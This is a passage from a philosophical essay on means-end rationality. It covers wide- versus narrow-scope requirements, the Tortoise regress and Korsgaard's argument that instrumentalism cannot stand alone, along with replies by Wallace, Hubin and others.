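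Two worries about the formula remain. One is that people can believe something without being certain of it. Suppose I believe that I will arrive on time only if I steal my neighbour's car, which I refuse to do, but I think there is a very small chance that I could make it by bicycle. Some philosophers think I can still rationally intend to arrive on time. Others would call this my aim or my hope and deny that I should intend it.

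The other worry is that the formula covers more than means in Sylvan's preferred narrow sense. Someone who intends to order something light and vegetarian, and sees that the only such dish is a salad, would be incoherent if she did not intend to order it. But she may want the salad for its own sake. Sylvan concludes that much of the reasoning philosophers call instrumental is really about what people act for the sake of. One could equally conclude that the requirement concerns carrying out intentions in general, and that "means-end" is a slightly misleading name for it.

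### Narrow scope, wide scope and the ruler

So far this describes only what a violation looks like. There are two ways to state the requirement itself:

- **Narrow scope:** If you intend to do E and believe that you will do E only if you now intend to do M, then rationality requires you to intend to do M.
- **Wide scope:** Rationality requires that, if you intend to do E and believe that you will do E only if you now intend to do M, then you intend to do M.

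The two readings differ in how much comes after "rationality requires". On the narrow-scope reading, someone who has the end and the belief must intend the means. On the wide-scope reading, she must avoid combining the end and the belief with not intending the means, which she can do by changing any one of the three.

The most influential argument for the wide-scope reading concerns a ruler who is set on keeping power.

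1. The ruler intends to stay in power, and believes that he will do so only if he now intends to kill his rival.
2. By the narrow-scope requirement, rationality requires him to intend to kill his rival.
3. If people ought to do what rationality requires of them, he ought to intend to kill his rival.

This is the bootstrapping that Darwall wanted to avoid.

John Broome and Wallace both reply that the second step is mistaken. Rationality requires the ruler to give up his intention to stay in power, give up his belief about what that takes, or intend the killing. It does not follow that rationality requires the killing in particular. Wallace compares the requirement to the way logic bears on belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. These beliefs commit him to believing that he can fly, but only in the sense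 that he cannot coherently keep both and deny that he can fly. He ought instead to stop believing that he is Superman.

Schroeder and Niko Kolodny, among others, object that the wide-scope reading makes the three ways of satisfying the requirement look equally good. If the swimmer stops believing that he has to register merely because he does not intend to, he is thinking wishfully, yet he satisfies the requirement just as fully as if he registers. Wide-scopers can answer that a state of mind may be coherent even though the person reached it badly, and that a separate rule forbids basing a belief on what one would like to be true. It is reasonable to treat this rule as separate, because we object to wishful thinking even when it has nothing to do with means and ends.

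A related complaint is that someone who gives up the end escapes the requirement rather than complying with it. The ruler's case suggests that this distinction matters little. He should give up his intention to stay in power if the alternative is murder, and once he has done so he is not incoherent, whether we call this escape or compliance.

A more serious objection is that some people cannot change their ends. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* supposes that the ruler is psychologically unable to give up either his ambition or his belief that achieving it requires killing his rival. He can then become coherent only by intending to kill his rival. If he ought to be coherent, and people ought to take the necessary means to whatever they ought to do, then he ought to intend the killing after all.

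Raz has an argument that does not require the ruler to be stuck. If there is a reason to be coherent, and people have a reason to do anything that would make them conform to their reasons, then the ruler has some reason to intend the killing, because that is one way of becoming coherent. Wide-scopers can reject the principle about sufficient means, and the case of the president with the headache shows why they should. If Raz insists that the president does have a reason to launch the missile, but one that is hugely outweighed, then wide-scopers can say the same about the ruler's reason to kill, and the conclusion is no longer a particular problem for them.

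This reply does not help with the ruler who cannot change, because his case relies on the better-supported principle about necessary means. Broome rejects that principle too, but Kiesewetter's defence of it makes this rejection hard to defend. Wide-scopers have an easier reply, which is to reject the assumption in both arguments that the ruler has a reason to be coherent, or that he ought to be. They can still hold that the wide-scope requirement correctly describes what coherence is, and that the ruler is incoherent until he changes something.

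### Is there any reason to be coherent?

It is hard to say what a reason to be coherent would be. Reasons for belief are normally evidence that the belief is true, and reasons for intentions are normally good features of the action. The fact that a set of attitudes would fit together better is neither. A reason to be a generally coherent person would not show that there is a reason to be coherent on each occasion, least of all when the end is murder.

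Kolodny and Kiesewetter conclude that we do not need such a reason. On their view, incoherent people always go wrong by ignoring some other reason. If a madman intends to start a world war, believes he must launch a missile to do so, and does not intend to launch one, he has at least one attitude he ought not to have, the intention to start a war. They think every case of incoherence involves a similar fault, which may lie in the end, the belief or the missing intention.

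Harmless ends are the obvious difficulty. Suppose you may go to the supermarket today but don't have to. You intend to go, and you believe, correctly and on good evidence, that you must get on your bike to do so, but you don't intend to get on it. You are also free to leave the bike where it is. Your attitudes are incoherent together, even though none of them is at fault on its own.

Kolodny has suggested that forming the intention to go to the supermarket can itself give you more reason to get on your bike, but this revives the worry that people could create reasons just by making up their minds. Kiesewetter's answer is better. An intention that you won't carry out is likely to waste your time and attention, so even when the end is optional, you have reason not to keep it while ignoring the means. A fuller argument supports the same conclusion. You do not intend to get on your bike, and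 you ought to know this. You also ought to believe that without that intention you will not get to the supermarket. So you ought to believe that you will not get there, which makes it pointless to go on intending to. Since keeping a pointless intention has some disadvantage, it would always be better to have neither intention than to have only the intention to go.

The argument depends on the questionable claim that people ought to know what they do not intend. Even if it works, it is incomplete. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss and believes that to do so she must intend to poison the office coffee, but she does not intend to poison it. She knows that she ought to give up the murder, but decides to poison the coffee instead. Judged by her reasons, she has made things worse. Yet she now meets some standard that she did not meet before, and it is hard to identify that standard by appealing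 only to her reasons.

A defender might say that she could not have given up the murder without becoming coherent, so in becoming coherent she has done one thing she ought to do. But she also could not have given up the murder without making it true that she either gives it up or stays incoherent. By the same logic, she would have been meeting a requirement all along just by staying incoherent. The letter example raised a similar problem, because "posting or burning" was too easy to satisfy.

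Kolodny also has an explanation of why incoherence looks like a failure to respond to a reason. He thinks that when we tell people they are being irrational, we are pointing out something they themselves believe they have reason to do. This fits a person who believes she ought to apologise but does not intend to. It fits the swimmer less well, because he may have no opinion about whether he has reason to swim or to register.

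Raz's view is more deflationary. He compares our ability to fit means to ends with our ability to see. The ability is valuable because people who reason well are more likely to do what they have reason to do. A person in whom it fails is not functioning properly, but it doesn't follow that there was any reason to exercise it on that occasion. If someone is stuck with the intention to kill his boss, nothing is gained by his being good at finding the means. Raz can easily explain the case of the ruler, who has no reason to plan a murder and is merely malfunctioning if he fails to.

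The objection to Raz is that irrationality seems to call for a response in a way that poor eyesight does not. If you tell the swimmer that his plans are incoherent, you are advising him to fix them, and if he notices the problem himself, he will feel some pressure to change his mind one way or the other. Raz can explain this pressure by saying that a properly working mind tends to correct itself. Whether this explanation is enough depends on how much authority the pressure has. It seems to have very little in the murderer's case, which counts in Raz's favour.

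Michael Bratman tries to give coherence more authority than this. He thinks we have a reason to govern our own lives, and that this reason does not derive from anything else. He also thinks that being coherent is part of governing oneself, so someone who intends an end and neglects the means has, on that occasion, failed to take a stand about what to do. Instrumentalists cannot simply adopt this answer, because it relies on a reason that people have regardless of what they want.

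Bratman can also respond to the case of the ruler who is unable to give up his ambition. This ruler can no longer govern himself where power is concerned, so he has no reason to be coherent that could transmit to the killing. But he is still incoherent, so Bratman has to accept that people can violate the requirement without ignoring any reason to comply with it. Brunero adds a harder case, in which the ruler does not know that he is unable to give up his ambition. He reflects carefully, considers giving up power, and decides on the killing. That looks like self-government, and if it is, Bratman again faces the unwanted result that the ruler has a reason to kill.

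Wallace takes a different approach. He is a cognitivist about the requirement, which in this context means that he tries to derive it from the requirements on belief. His argument has only a few steps:

1. If you intend to do E, you believe that it is possible for you to do E.
2. You also believe that it is possible only if you intend to do M.
3. You do not intend to do M, and if you are minimally self-aware, you believe that you do not.

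These beliefs conflict, and you can remove the conflict only by giving up the end, forming the intention, or changing your mind about what is necessary. If this account is right, the swimmer makes the same general kind of mistake as someone who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and that he himself cannot.

Wallace prefers this to Broome's earlier proposal that to intend something is to be set on making it true, and that you then reason by logic from the end to whatever must be true if you achieve it. Wallace objects that he cannot drive to his eleven o'clock class without crushing the acorns that litter the street in autumn. He intends to get to class, but it would be odd if this required him to intend to crush acorns. Broome can reply that we need to intend only what is necessary as a means, not what is necessary as a consequence, but then he has to explain the difference.

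Cognitivism faces the objection that people can be wrong about their own intentions. If the swimmer falsely believes that he intends to register, his beliefs are consistent, but he still does not intend what he knows he must. Wallace answers that such mistakes are themselves irrational, because our intentions are normally easy for us to know. An intention that a person could not discover, such as an unconscious plan to avenge a childhood slight, would not seem to require them to take any means. This is plausible for such intentions, but less plausible for a man who has switched his shopping from Friday to Thursday and briefly forgotten, since his only fault seems to be a poor memory.

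A simpler reason for doubt is that Wallace's first step also cannot explain why it is incoherent to intend to go to tonight's game and intend not to go. One can consistently believe that going is possible and that not going is possible. Other cognitivists can explain the incoherence, because they hold that to intend to do something is to believe that one will do it. But a cyclist who tends to ride home on autopilot can intend to stop at a bookshop without believing that she will. It would be strange if means-end incoherence were a mistake in one's beliefs but contradictory intentions were a mistake of some other kind.

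Brunero proposed a more direct explanation in 2020. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the person carries it out. If the swimmer is right that he will swim only if he intends to register, and he does not intend to register, then he will not swim. So either his belief is false or his intention to swim will fail. This explains why it makes no difference whether the end is good, since the same conflict can arise for a poisoner or a physician.

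But attitudes that cannot all succeed are not always irrational. A careful author may believe each claim in her book and also admit in the preface that the book surely contains some mistakes. Her beliefs cannot all be true, but many philosophers think she is being sensible. Brunero therefore needs to explain why guaranteed failure is irrational for the swimmer but not for the author. His explanation also does not show why the swimmer should care about the failure, and when the end is a murder, we should be glad that the intention will fail.

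Worsnip (2021) holds that coherence provides reasons to deliberate in a certain way, not reasons for any particular belief or intention. In deliberating, the swimmer should rule out the combination of intending to swim, believing that he must intend to register, and not intending to register. His other reasons can then settle which of the remaining options to choose. This seems to handle the case of the ruler better than Bratman's view does, because a reason to rule out a combination is not obviously a reason to intend a murder, even if intending the murder is one of the options left.

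Worsnip says we should treat incoherent combinations of attitudes as off-limits simply because it is fitting to do so. Critics who follow Kolodny will find this unsatisfying, because people usually decide what to believe by looking at the evidence and what to do by looking at what is good or bad about their options. They seldom consider whether their attitudes are coherent. Worsnip can reply that a constraint may shape someone's thinking without her thinking about it, much as a chess player does not consider illegal moves. But a chess player who asks why she should follow the rules can be told that otherwise she would not be playing chess. We cannot give the same answer about plans if, as it seems, someone who plans to swim but does not register has still made a plan.

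## The case for means-end rationality as the default

Philosophers struggle to explain why the swimmer should care that his plans are incoherent, but many think means-end rationality is the one part of practical rationality that needs no defence. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), Robert Nozick called instrumental rationality the default theory because he thought every theory of rationality includes the advice to take effective means to one's ends. He added that it does not seem to need justifying, while anyone who proposes a further requirement must show that it belongs to rationality.

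Instrumentalists can turn Nozick's remark into a challenge, although he did not think that taking means to ends was the whole of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among those who argue that there must be another kind. The challenge is that if everyone accepts that people should take the means to their ends, then philosophers who want to add that certain ends are irrational should have to argue for the addition, and instrumentalism remains the default until they succeed.

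In *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, Jollimore (2005) observed that many philosophers often doubt whether people have reason to act morally, but hardly ever doubt whether people have reason to take effective steps towards their own goals. They treat the second kind of reason as "automatic", a word he traces to Foot's 1972 paper. They think that if an action would serve someone's goals, that is enough to show that the person has a reason to do it.

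Instrumentalism is attractive because it is hard to see what could support a conclusion about what to do, except that doing it would serve some goal or desire the person already has. Millgram raised this question in his doctoral dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), in order to attack instrumentalism. He thought the view was dominant mainly because philosophers could not see a clear alternative. If he was right, its popularity is not much evidence that it is true.

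A more ambitious defence is that nobody can do without means-end rationality, not even someone who asks for a justification of it. This argument draws on an old puzzle about logic.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

The puzzle comes from *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford and wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The Tortoise asks Achilles to consider two premises and a conclusion from Euclid's geometry:

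- **A:** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- **Z:** The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force him to accept Z.

1. Achilles asks the Tortoise to accept a further claim, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, as long as Achilles writes C down with the other premises.
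2. The Tortoise still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another "if" claim, which he might have failed to see. He is happy to grant it too, so Achilles writes it down as D.
3. Achilles now thinks he has won. If the Tortoise still refused, he says, "Logic would take you by the throat, and force you to do it". The Tortoise asks him to write that down as well, as E.

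When the narrator passes by some months later, they have reached step one thousand and one, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

Achilles's premises A and B already entail Z, so adding C, D and E does not make the argument any stronger. The Tortoise does not reach Z because he does not apply modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". When Achilles gets him to accept a statement of the rule, the Tortoise treats it as one more premise, and accepting it does not get him to Z unless he also applies the rule.

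Logic also does not require him to end up believing Z. If he had measured the two sides and found one longer, he should have reconsidered A or B. Similarly, the swimmer who does not register can become coherent by giving up the race.

### Adding an end

In the practical version, someone has ends but never takes the means to any of them. Suppose he intends to swim in a race and knows he must register, but does not. We might persuade him to adopt another end, that of being rational. He knows that to be rational he must either register or give up the race. But doing either for that purpose would be taking a means to his new end, and he doesn't take means to ends. The same would happen if we persuaded him to adopt a further end, such as pursuing rationality more seriously.

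The argument works only for someone who fails to take the means to any of his ends. A swimmer who is sensible about everything except this race might well respond to a new end, so if a friend bets him fifty pounds that he will never register, he may register to win the money. The regress therefore shows that people need some general readiness to take means to their ends, and that they cannot get it by adopting it as an end, but not that they must exercise it on every occasion.

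Railton's *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action* (1997) uses the regress to answer a sceptic who asks, "Why should I comply with the norms of practical rationality?" As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports his argument, the sceptic is asking whether being rational would advance her ends, so she is already committed to at least means-end rationality. If she thinks of this commitment as just one more end she could drop whenever she liked, Railton would tell her, "No, on pain of regress, it cannot be just another end of yours".

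The sceptic has a good reply, which the Encyclopedia credits in part to Wedgwood's *Railton on Normativity* (2005). She can agree that means-end rationality is not one of her ends and say that it is a capacity she exercises on them. This avoids the regress because she uses the capacity rather than merely approving of it. But she can still ask why she should use it, just as people who have a capacity to hold grudges can sensibly ask whether they should.

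Someone who asks whether she has reason to be means-end coherent may have to use means-end reasoning to investigate, as Railton's defenders might point out. But her using it does not settle the answer, just as someone can use her eyes to read an optician's report that her eyesight is poor. The answer is also disputed. Raz thinks there is sometimes no reason at all to be coherent, and he can hold this view without giving up his ability to plan.

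### Dreier's further step

James Dreier (2001) took the argument further. We normally give people a reason to believe something by getting them to accept premises that support it, but this does not work with the Tortoise. Dreier argued that we likewise cannot give reasons for action to someone who never reasons from ends to means, so accepting means-end rationality is a condition of being receptive to reasons at all. As Jollimore explains, Ann, the agent in the argument, does not have to acknowledge any principle of means-end rationality, but she must be motivated to act as it requires. Dreier concluded that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons", which seems to amount to a desire-based theory.

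Much of the argument's appeal comes from a contrast with morality. Suppose Ann does not care about keeping her promises. If we could get her to adopt this as an end, she would start to keep them, provided that she takes the means to her ends. But if she generally failed to take the means to her ends, giving her a new end would not help, because she would tend not to take the means to that end either. Means-end rationality therefore seems more basic than any moral rule.

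But we need to distinguish the abilities Ann needs to respond to reasons from the source of those reasons. She cannot learn anything from a letter unless she can read, but the news in the letter does not come from her ability to read. Value-based theorists can agree with Dreier that people need a disposition to take means to ends. If Solaika never takes the means to any end, she will not wade into a pond to save a toddler she sees drowning. Her reason to wade in could still come from the danger to the child and not from any desire of hers.

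Jollimore makes the same objection by returning to Carroll's regress. If Dreier's reasoning were sound, the regress should also show that the only ultimate reasons for belief are those a person can reach by applying modus ponens. Few people would accept that. If the evidence available to the Tortoise supports Z, he plausibly has a reason to believe Z even though he will not draw the conclusion. This suggests that a person can have a reason without being able to respond to it, so the disposition may not be necessary for having reasons, let alone their only source.

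Jollimore compares moral reasons with scientific evidence. Someone could doubt that the sciences provide compelling evidence without making any mistake in logic. We might call such a person unreasonable or foolhardy, but Jollimore thinks it would be a stretch to call them irrational. No one infers from this that scientific findings are not really reasons for belief. Moral reasons might likewise be reasons that a coherent person can fail to appreciate. Jollimore also points out that formal methods of reasoning need starting material that some other method must supply. Deduction does not supply our first beliefs, just as a principle about means does not supply final ends.

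The contrast with promises shows only that if Ann adopts an end and takes means to her ends, she will *do* something new. To conclude that she also has a new *reason*, we have to assume that adopting an end creates one, which brings back the bootstrapping problem. According to Jollimore, Dreier's rule is that if you desire something and believe that you will get it by acting in a certain way, you ought to act in that way. This rule goes well beyond what the regress supports, because to avoid being like the Tortoise, Ann needs only a tendency to either take the means or give up the end.

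The regress is probably not special to means and ends either. Take the person who believes she ought to apologise but does not intend to. Suppose we persuade her that she ought to do whatever she believes she ought to do. If she never acts on her beliefs about what she ought to do, this new belief will not move her any more than the old one did. So if the regress gives the means-end requirement a special status, it gives the same status to the requirement to intend what you believe you ought to do. And someone who meets this requirement may have views about which ends are worth pursuing.

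In 2009 Korsgaard also used the regress to argue against realists, who hold that there are facts about what people ought to do. If a realist says it is a fact that we ought to be coherent, a sceptic can ask why she ought to apply that fact to her own actions, and she can ask the same about any further fact the realist mentions. Realists can reply that a person who asks why she should do what she ought to do has not understood what "ought" means. This reply is reasonable, but someone who says that we ought to help people in danger can make it too, so it gives no advantage to means-end rationality.

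### Who has the burden of proof?

Nozick's remark relies on the idea that instrumentalists claim less than their opponents and so have less to defend. It does not depend on the regress. Thomas Schmidt, in *Instrumentalism about Practical Reason* (2016), argues that instrumentalism is not the weaker theory in any sense that would shift the burden of proof onto its rivals.

Logical weakness is not a good reason to treat instrumentalism as the default, because instrumentalism is not weaker than the theories its opponents usually hold. "She owns a pet" is weaker than "she owns a cat", because the second claim entails the first but not the other way round. Someone who says only that she owns a pet therefore runs less risk of being wrong. Instrumentalists claim both that practical rationality requires people to take suitable means to their ends and that it requires nothing else. Their opponents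 usually accept the first claim and reject the second, so the opposing theory contradicts instrumentalism rather than entailing it. The two sides share only the means-end requirement, and accepting that does not make someone an instrumentalist, since Kant accepted it and was not one.

Instrumentalists who appeal instead to simplicity face the problem that their theory contains one requirement, and a theory with none would be simpler. *Practical Nihilism* places instrumentalism between Kantian theories and nihilism, the view that there are no practical reasons. If the simplest theory is the default, then the default is nihilism, or the scepticism that some scholars find in Hume. Korsgaard uses instrumentalism's middle position to argue that means-end rationality cannot stand alone.

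Making few demands can also be a weakness in a theory. In *Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin recalls a king in a story by Antoine de Saint-Exupéry who is never disobeyed because he commands only what his subjects would do anyway, and who therefore has no authority. Hubin defends Humean instrumentalism against critics who think it is as ineffective as this king. The need for this defense shows that making few demands is not enough to protect a theory from objections.

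Instrumentalists also do not always claim less about reasons than value-based theorists do. Those who hold a simple desire-based theory must say that the efficient assassin Villanelle has a reason to buy a sharp cleaver. Value-based theorists can deny this, so these instrumentalists have to explain why she has this reason.

Some philosophers reject even the part that Nozick thought everyone shared. Macleod, in *Instrumental Rationality and the Instrumental Doctrine*, argues that means cannot be rational unless the ends they serve are rational. He begins with ends that people pursue only for the sake of something further. Suppose a traveller who wants to see Alaska saves up for a ticket to Florida. Saving is an effective way to get the ticket, but even an instrumentalist will say that saving makes no sense, because buying the ticket makes no sense. Macleod thinks the same holds for all ends.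 Instrumentalists can answer that a final end can't be faulted for failing to serve a further end, but this assumes that nothing else could be wrong with it, which Macleod denies.

Sylvan thinks that practical rationality can do without a means-end requirement. Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, doubts that any such norm exists independently of people's desires. He thinks that a genuine norm must be one that people can violate but can reasonably be expected to follow, and he finds no version of the means-end norm that meets both conditions. These are minority views, but they show that not every theory includes the means-end requirement.

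The best remaining argument for the default supports the claim that rationality requires nothing beyond means-end rationality. If nobody has any evidence of unicorns, we can reasonably believe that there are none, and instrumentalists may say the same about irrational final ends. But there is at least apparent evidence of such ends. Letting a toddler drown to keep one's clothes dry looks like a failure to respond to a reason, much as neglecting to register for a race one wants to swim looks like a mistake. An instrumentalist who trusts the second impression and dismisses the first has to explain why. Perhaps it is enough that people agree more widely about the second case, though wide agreement about one requirement is not evidence that there are no others.

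Nozick was right that in most debates about practical rationality nobody has to begin by defending the means-end requirement, and that anyone who proposes a further requirement should argue for it. Railton and Dreier were right that people could not act on their reasons without some ability to fit means to ends. But these points don't make instrumentalism the default. Its distinctive claim is that rationality requires nothing beyond the means-end requirement, and instrumentalists have to argue for that claim just as their opponents have to argue against it.

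## Korsgaard's argument that means-end rationality cannot stand alone

Nozick thought the means-end requirement hardly needed justifying, and most philosophers seem to have agreed. They argued about whether practical reason also requires morality or prudence, but said very little about why it requires people to take the means to their ends. Christine Korsgaard took up that question in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997). She concluded that instrumentalism is incoherent, because nobody could be required to take the means to their ends unless there were also principles about which ends to adopt.

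One of Korsgaard's examples is Howard, who knows he needs a medical treatment that involves injections but refuses it only because he is terrified of needles. Suppose he will die young without the treatment, and he has made staying alive one of his ends. Most people would call him irrational, but she doubts that an instrumentalist can explain what is irrational about him.

### The argument in steps

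1. A requirement must be one that people could break.
2. If a person's end is whatever he most wants, or whatever he is actually pursuing, he cannot fail to take what he believes are the means to it.
3. So if the means-end requirement really is a requirement, having an end must be something more than wanting or pursuing it.
4. What more it involves is that the end has authority over him: he ought to pursue it even when he would rather do something else. An end gets this authority when he wills it, committing himself to it as if he were making a law for himself.
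5. No principle about means can give an end authority. Only a principle about ends can.
6. So unless there are principles that direct people to adopt certain ends, there is no requirement to take the means.

Korsgaard thinks Hume assumed that what a person does shows what he wants most, and that this is his end. On that assumption, if Howard gets as far as the clinic's car park and drives home, his end was to avoid the needle, and driving home was an excellent means to it. If he had gone in, his end would have been to stay alive, and going in would have been the means. Whatever he does, he complies with the requirement to take the means to his end. His fear only settles which end he prefers, and Atheist Ethicist's *Korsgaard 03* (2018), a blog post on her paper, quotes the line "reason has nothing to say about what ends we should prefer".

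We can call Howard irrational only if staying alive was still his end in the car park, although at that moment he wanted to leave more than anything else. If we define a person's ends as the things he has reason to want, we bring in a standard for ends. If we say instead that Howard "really" wants to live, Korsgaard replies that we must add that people ought to do what they really want when they are tempted not to, which is also a standard for ends. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, describes this as a dilemma inside a dilemma. Instrumentalists must separate a person's ends from his conduct or their principle will be trivial, but each way of doing so seems to commit them to more than instrumentalism.

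### Must it be possible to break a requirement?

Korsgaard defends her starting point by comparing two uses of "ought". If someone left the office an hour ago, we may say that she ought to be home by now, which is only a prediction. Korsgaard (1999), in *The Myth of Egoism*, argues that if nobody could knowingly neglect the means to an end, "you ought to see a dentist about that tooth" would also be only a prediction, namely that you would be moved to go once you understood your situation. Many reliable predictions about people have nothing to do with rationality. If people always cried and stamped their feet when criticised, that would not make it rational.

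Korsgaard's premise that a rule can guide people only if they can break it is a little too strong. Hubin imagines a man in Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which people believed they were giving electric shocks to a stranger. The man refuses to continue because he thinks it wrong to harm the innocent. The shocks were fake, so he could not have broken that rule by pressing the button, yet the rule guided him. Examining the premise in 2004, Douglas Lavin distinguished the claim that some action must count as breaking a requirement from the stronger claim that the agent must be capable of going wrong. The stronger claim has the odd implication that a perfectly rational being, who could never go wrong, is not subject to any principles of reason.

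Neither point helps someone who identifies Howard's end with whatever he pursues. On that view he could never violate the rule, because its content changes to fit what he does. Hubin agrees with Korsgaard about this but objects to what she thinks instrumentalists must say next.

### Kant on willing the means

Korsgaard takes her account of willing from Kant, who wrote that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that are in his power. Kant called this claim analytic, meaning true because of what willing is, and thought it needed "no special discussion". As it stands, the claim seems to imply that Howard's case is impossible. Since he does not will the injections, he could not have willed to stay alive, and once again nobody would be able to break the requirement.

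But Kant added the qualification "so far as reason has decisive influence on his actions", which Korsgaard uses in her interpretation. Willing an end, unlike wishing for it, means setting yourself to bring it about, which commits you to the means you believe necessary. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view, willing an end includes making this commitment but not living up to it. Similarly, people who break a promise still made it and committed themselves to keeping it. Howard has willed to stay alive, but he is failing to do what he committed himself to.

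Philosophers call this kind of view constitutivism, because it derives the requirements of reason from what acting or willing consists in. Korsgaard compares these requirements to the rules of English grammar. Being guided by the rules is part of what speaking English is, though a speaker may still make mistakes. The rules describe what she is doing and also set the standard for correcting her.

Korsgaard thinks Kant had not fully reached this view when he wrote the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). She reads him there as a "dogmatic rationalist" who holds that people should take the means to their ends simply because a perfectly rational agent would.

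### Her case against the rationalist

Korsgaard attacks the rationalist view that the means-end requirement is one more truth about reasons, which people can discover and then act on. *Metaethics and Its Discontents* (2012) describes her target as a realist who grounds requirements by positing "certain normative facts or entities" to which they refer.

Korsgaard objects that this cannot explain how the requirement moves anyone to act. Howard might accept that people with his end have a reason to have the injections, much as he accepts that he has a certain blood type, but he still has to apply this truth to what he does next. Giving him further truths to apply only starts the regress that she later used against realists. Korsgaard says that a person is logical because she puts her premises together and so brings herself to the conclusion. She thinks practical reasoning is likewise something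 people do, not an effect that judgements have on them.

Korsgaard is right that knowing a truth about reasons is different from being guided by it. But a rationalist can accept this and say that rational people are disposed to respond to such truths, and that Howard's fear is interfering with his disposition. The rationalist does not need to add another truth to connect knowing with being guided. Korsgaard's account has a similar problem, because Howard can know that he has committed himself to staying alive and still drive home. If she can call him irrational for ignoring that commitment, the rationalist can say the same about ignoring a reason he knows he has.

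### Hampton's argument from parity

In 1998 Hampton defended the point, which she credited Hume with seeing, that a naturalist would find a means-end norm as hard to accommodate as a moral one. Many philosophers who doubt that there are moral requirements find it mysterious that Solaika could be obliged to save a drowning child whether or not she cares, but they are not puzzled that Howard ought to have the injections, because he has an end that the injections serve.

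Howard's end explains why the requirement is about injections in particular, but not why a person with an end ought to take the means. This "ought" applies to him in the car park even though his fear has left him with no inclination to go in. If no fact that science could discover determines what Solaika ought to do regardless of her inclinations, it is hard to see how such a fact could determine what Howard ought to do.

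Korsgaard (2024) makes a similar point about Kant's terms in *How We Can Be Free*. A particular hypothetical imperative, such as "you ought to exercise", applies only to people with a suitable end. But the principle that people must take the means to the ends they will applies to every rational being, whatever their ends, so she says it is not itself hypothetical. Thomas Hill disagrees, because we cannot derive any particular action from the principle until we know a person's ends. However we classify it, an instrumentalist who accepts the principle is committed to a requirement that nobody can escape by changing ends.

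Hampton's argument removes one reason for treating means-end rationality as respectable and morality as suspect, but it does not show that there are any moral requirements. Someone who accepts that the two are on a par could reject both, as Hume did on the sceptical reading.

### Ends that people do not endorse

In the fourth step of her argument, Korsgaard claims that willing an end gives it authority in the eyes of the person who wills it. She writes that "your willing the end in a sense makes it good" (quoted in Kong 2012, *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*).

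The weak-willed man who tracks down a bottle of rum already counts against this, and Wallace gives a starker example. He imagines resolving, in a spiteful mood, to burn all his roommate's books without thinking there is anything good about doing so. Korsgaard argues that a choice is the agent's own only if he could fail to carry it out, and that he must therefore be committed to a general principle his conduct could violate. Wallace answers that a plan is enough to make failure possible. Someone who resolves to burn all the books but forgets the cookbooks in the kitchen has failed to do what he resolved to do, whether or not he ever approved of it.

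Howard could be in the same position. Suppose he decides to avoid the injections, though he thinks this stupid and cowardly, and knows he can avoid them only if he intends to ring the clinic now. If he doesn't intend to ring, he is incoherent about the means to his end, even though that end has no authority for him.

Korsgaard's best reply is that if I am to stay committed to an end in spite of distractions and weakness, I need something better to say to myself than "this is what I wanted yesterday". Wallace thinks the book-burner can say that he has resolved to do it. But Wallace admits that she has a point about longer plans. It would be peculiar for someone to plan to watch a game next Saturday while sincerely believing that he ought to spend the day at the office, since he would be hoping not to carry out his plan. Wallace also grants, in a note, that the book-burner will almost certainly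 stop if he gets interested in a football match on television.

This suggests that people who see nothing good in their ends tend not to keep them for long, but still have those ends until they give them up. Korsgaard could insist that such people are not really willing anything and are only driven by anger or fear. But then she could not explain why Howard is incoherent if he fails to ring the clinic.

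Wallace also rejects the comparison with belief that makes Korsgaard's view tempting. Saying "it is raining, but I don't believe it" is paradoxical because to believe something is to be committed to its truth. There is no similar paradox in "I really ought to go to the office, but I'm going to stay at home".

### One lapse, and not caring about agency

Another of Korsgaard's arguments for the requirement does not depend on endorsing ends. If I always give in to timidity, idleness or depression, she says, then "I never really will an end". On her view, one desire after another moves me, and there is no agent to will anything.

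Niko Kolodny and Robert Shaver have pointed out that this argument shows too little. Howard fails to take the means to his end only once, because he fears needles. He still keeps his job, feeds his children and pays his bills, so he is in no danger of ceasing to be an agent. The argument gives him a reason not to fail like this too often, but no reason to have the injection this afternoon.

The comparison with grammar gives Korsgaard a better answer. A grammatical mistake is a mistake even if the speaker makes only one in her life and is in no danger of losing the ability to speak. Likewise, Howard can fail by the standards of what he is doing, whatever happens to his agency in the long run. This explains why every lapse is a failure, but not yet why Howard should care. It also leaves Korsgaard closer than she would like to Raz, who thinks that an incoherent person is malfunctioning but may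 have no reason to be coherent.

David Enoch pressed this last question in 2006 by imagining a sceptic who grants that he may not count as an agent unless he follows certain principles. The sceptic asks why he should be an agent rather than a "shmagent", who does something very like acting without following those principles. Enoch accepts that people cannot help being agents, but he denies that this gives them a reason to meet the standards of agency, since people can find themselves engaged in an activity they have no reason to do well.

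Korsgaard replies that the sceptic cannot step outside agency, because wanting to know what he has reason to do is already part of being an agent. That is a good reply to someone who thinks he can opt out of agency, but Enoch's sceptic has conceded that he can't and still wants to know why it matters. Howard probably does not care whether he is an agent, but he does want to live. An instrumentalist may well think that we should look to this desire for his reason to have the injections.

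### Hubin's and Finlay's replies

Hubin accepts that instrumentalists need to distinguish people's ends from their conduct, but thinks they can do it easily. A person's ultimate ends are the things she values for their own sake, and her pursuits are whatever she tries to achieve. In his example, Amelia wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She pursues harmony because she thinks it will lead to one, but only standing up for herself would work. Her pursuits therefore do not serve her ends, and an instrumentalist can advise her to change them. Similarly, Howard may value a long life far more than an afternoon without needles, whatever he does in the car park.

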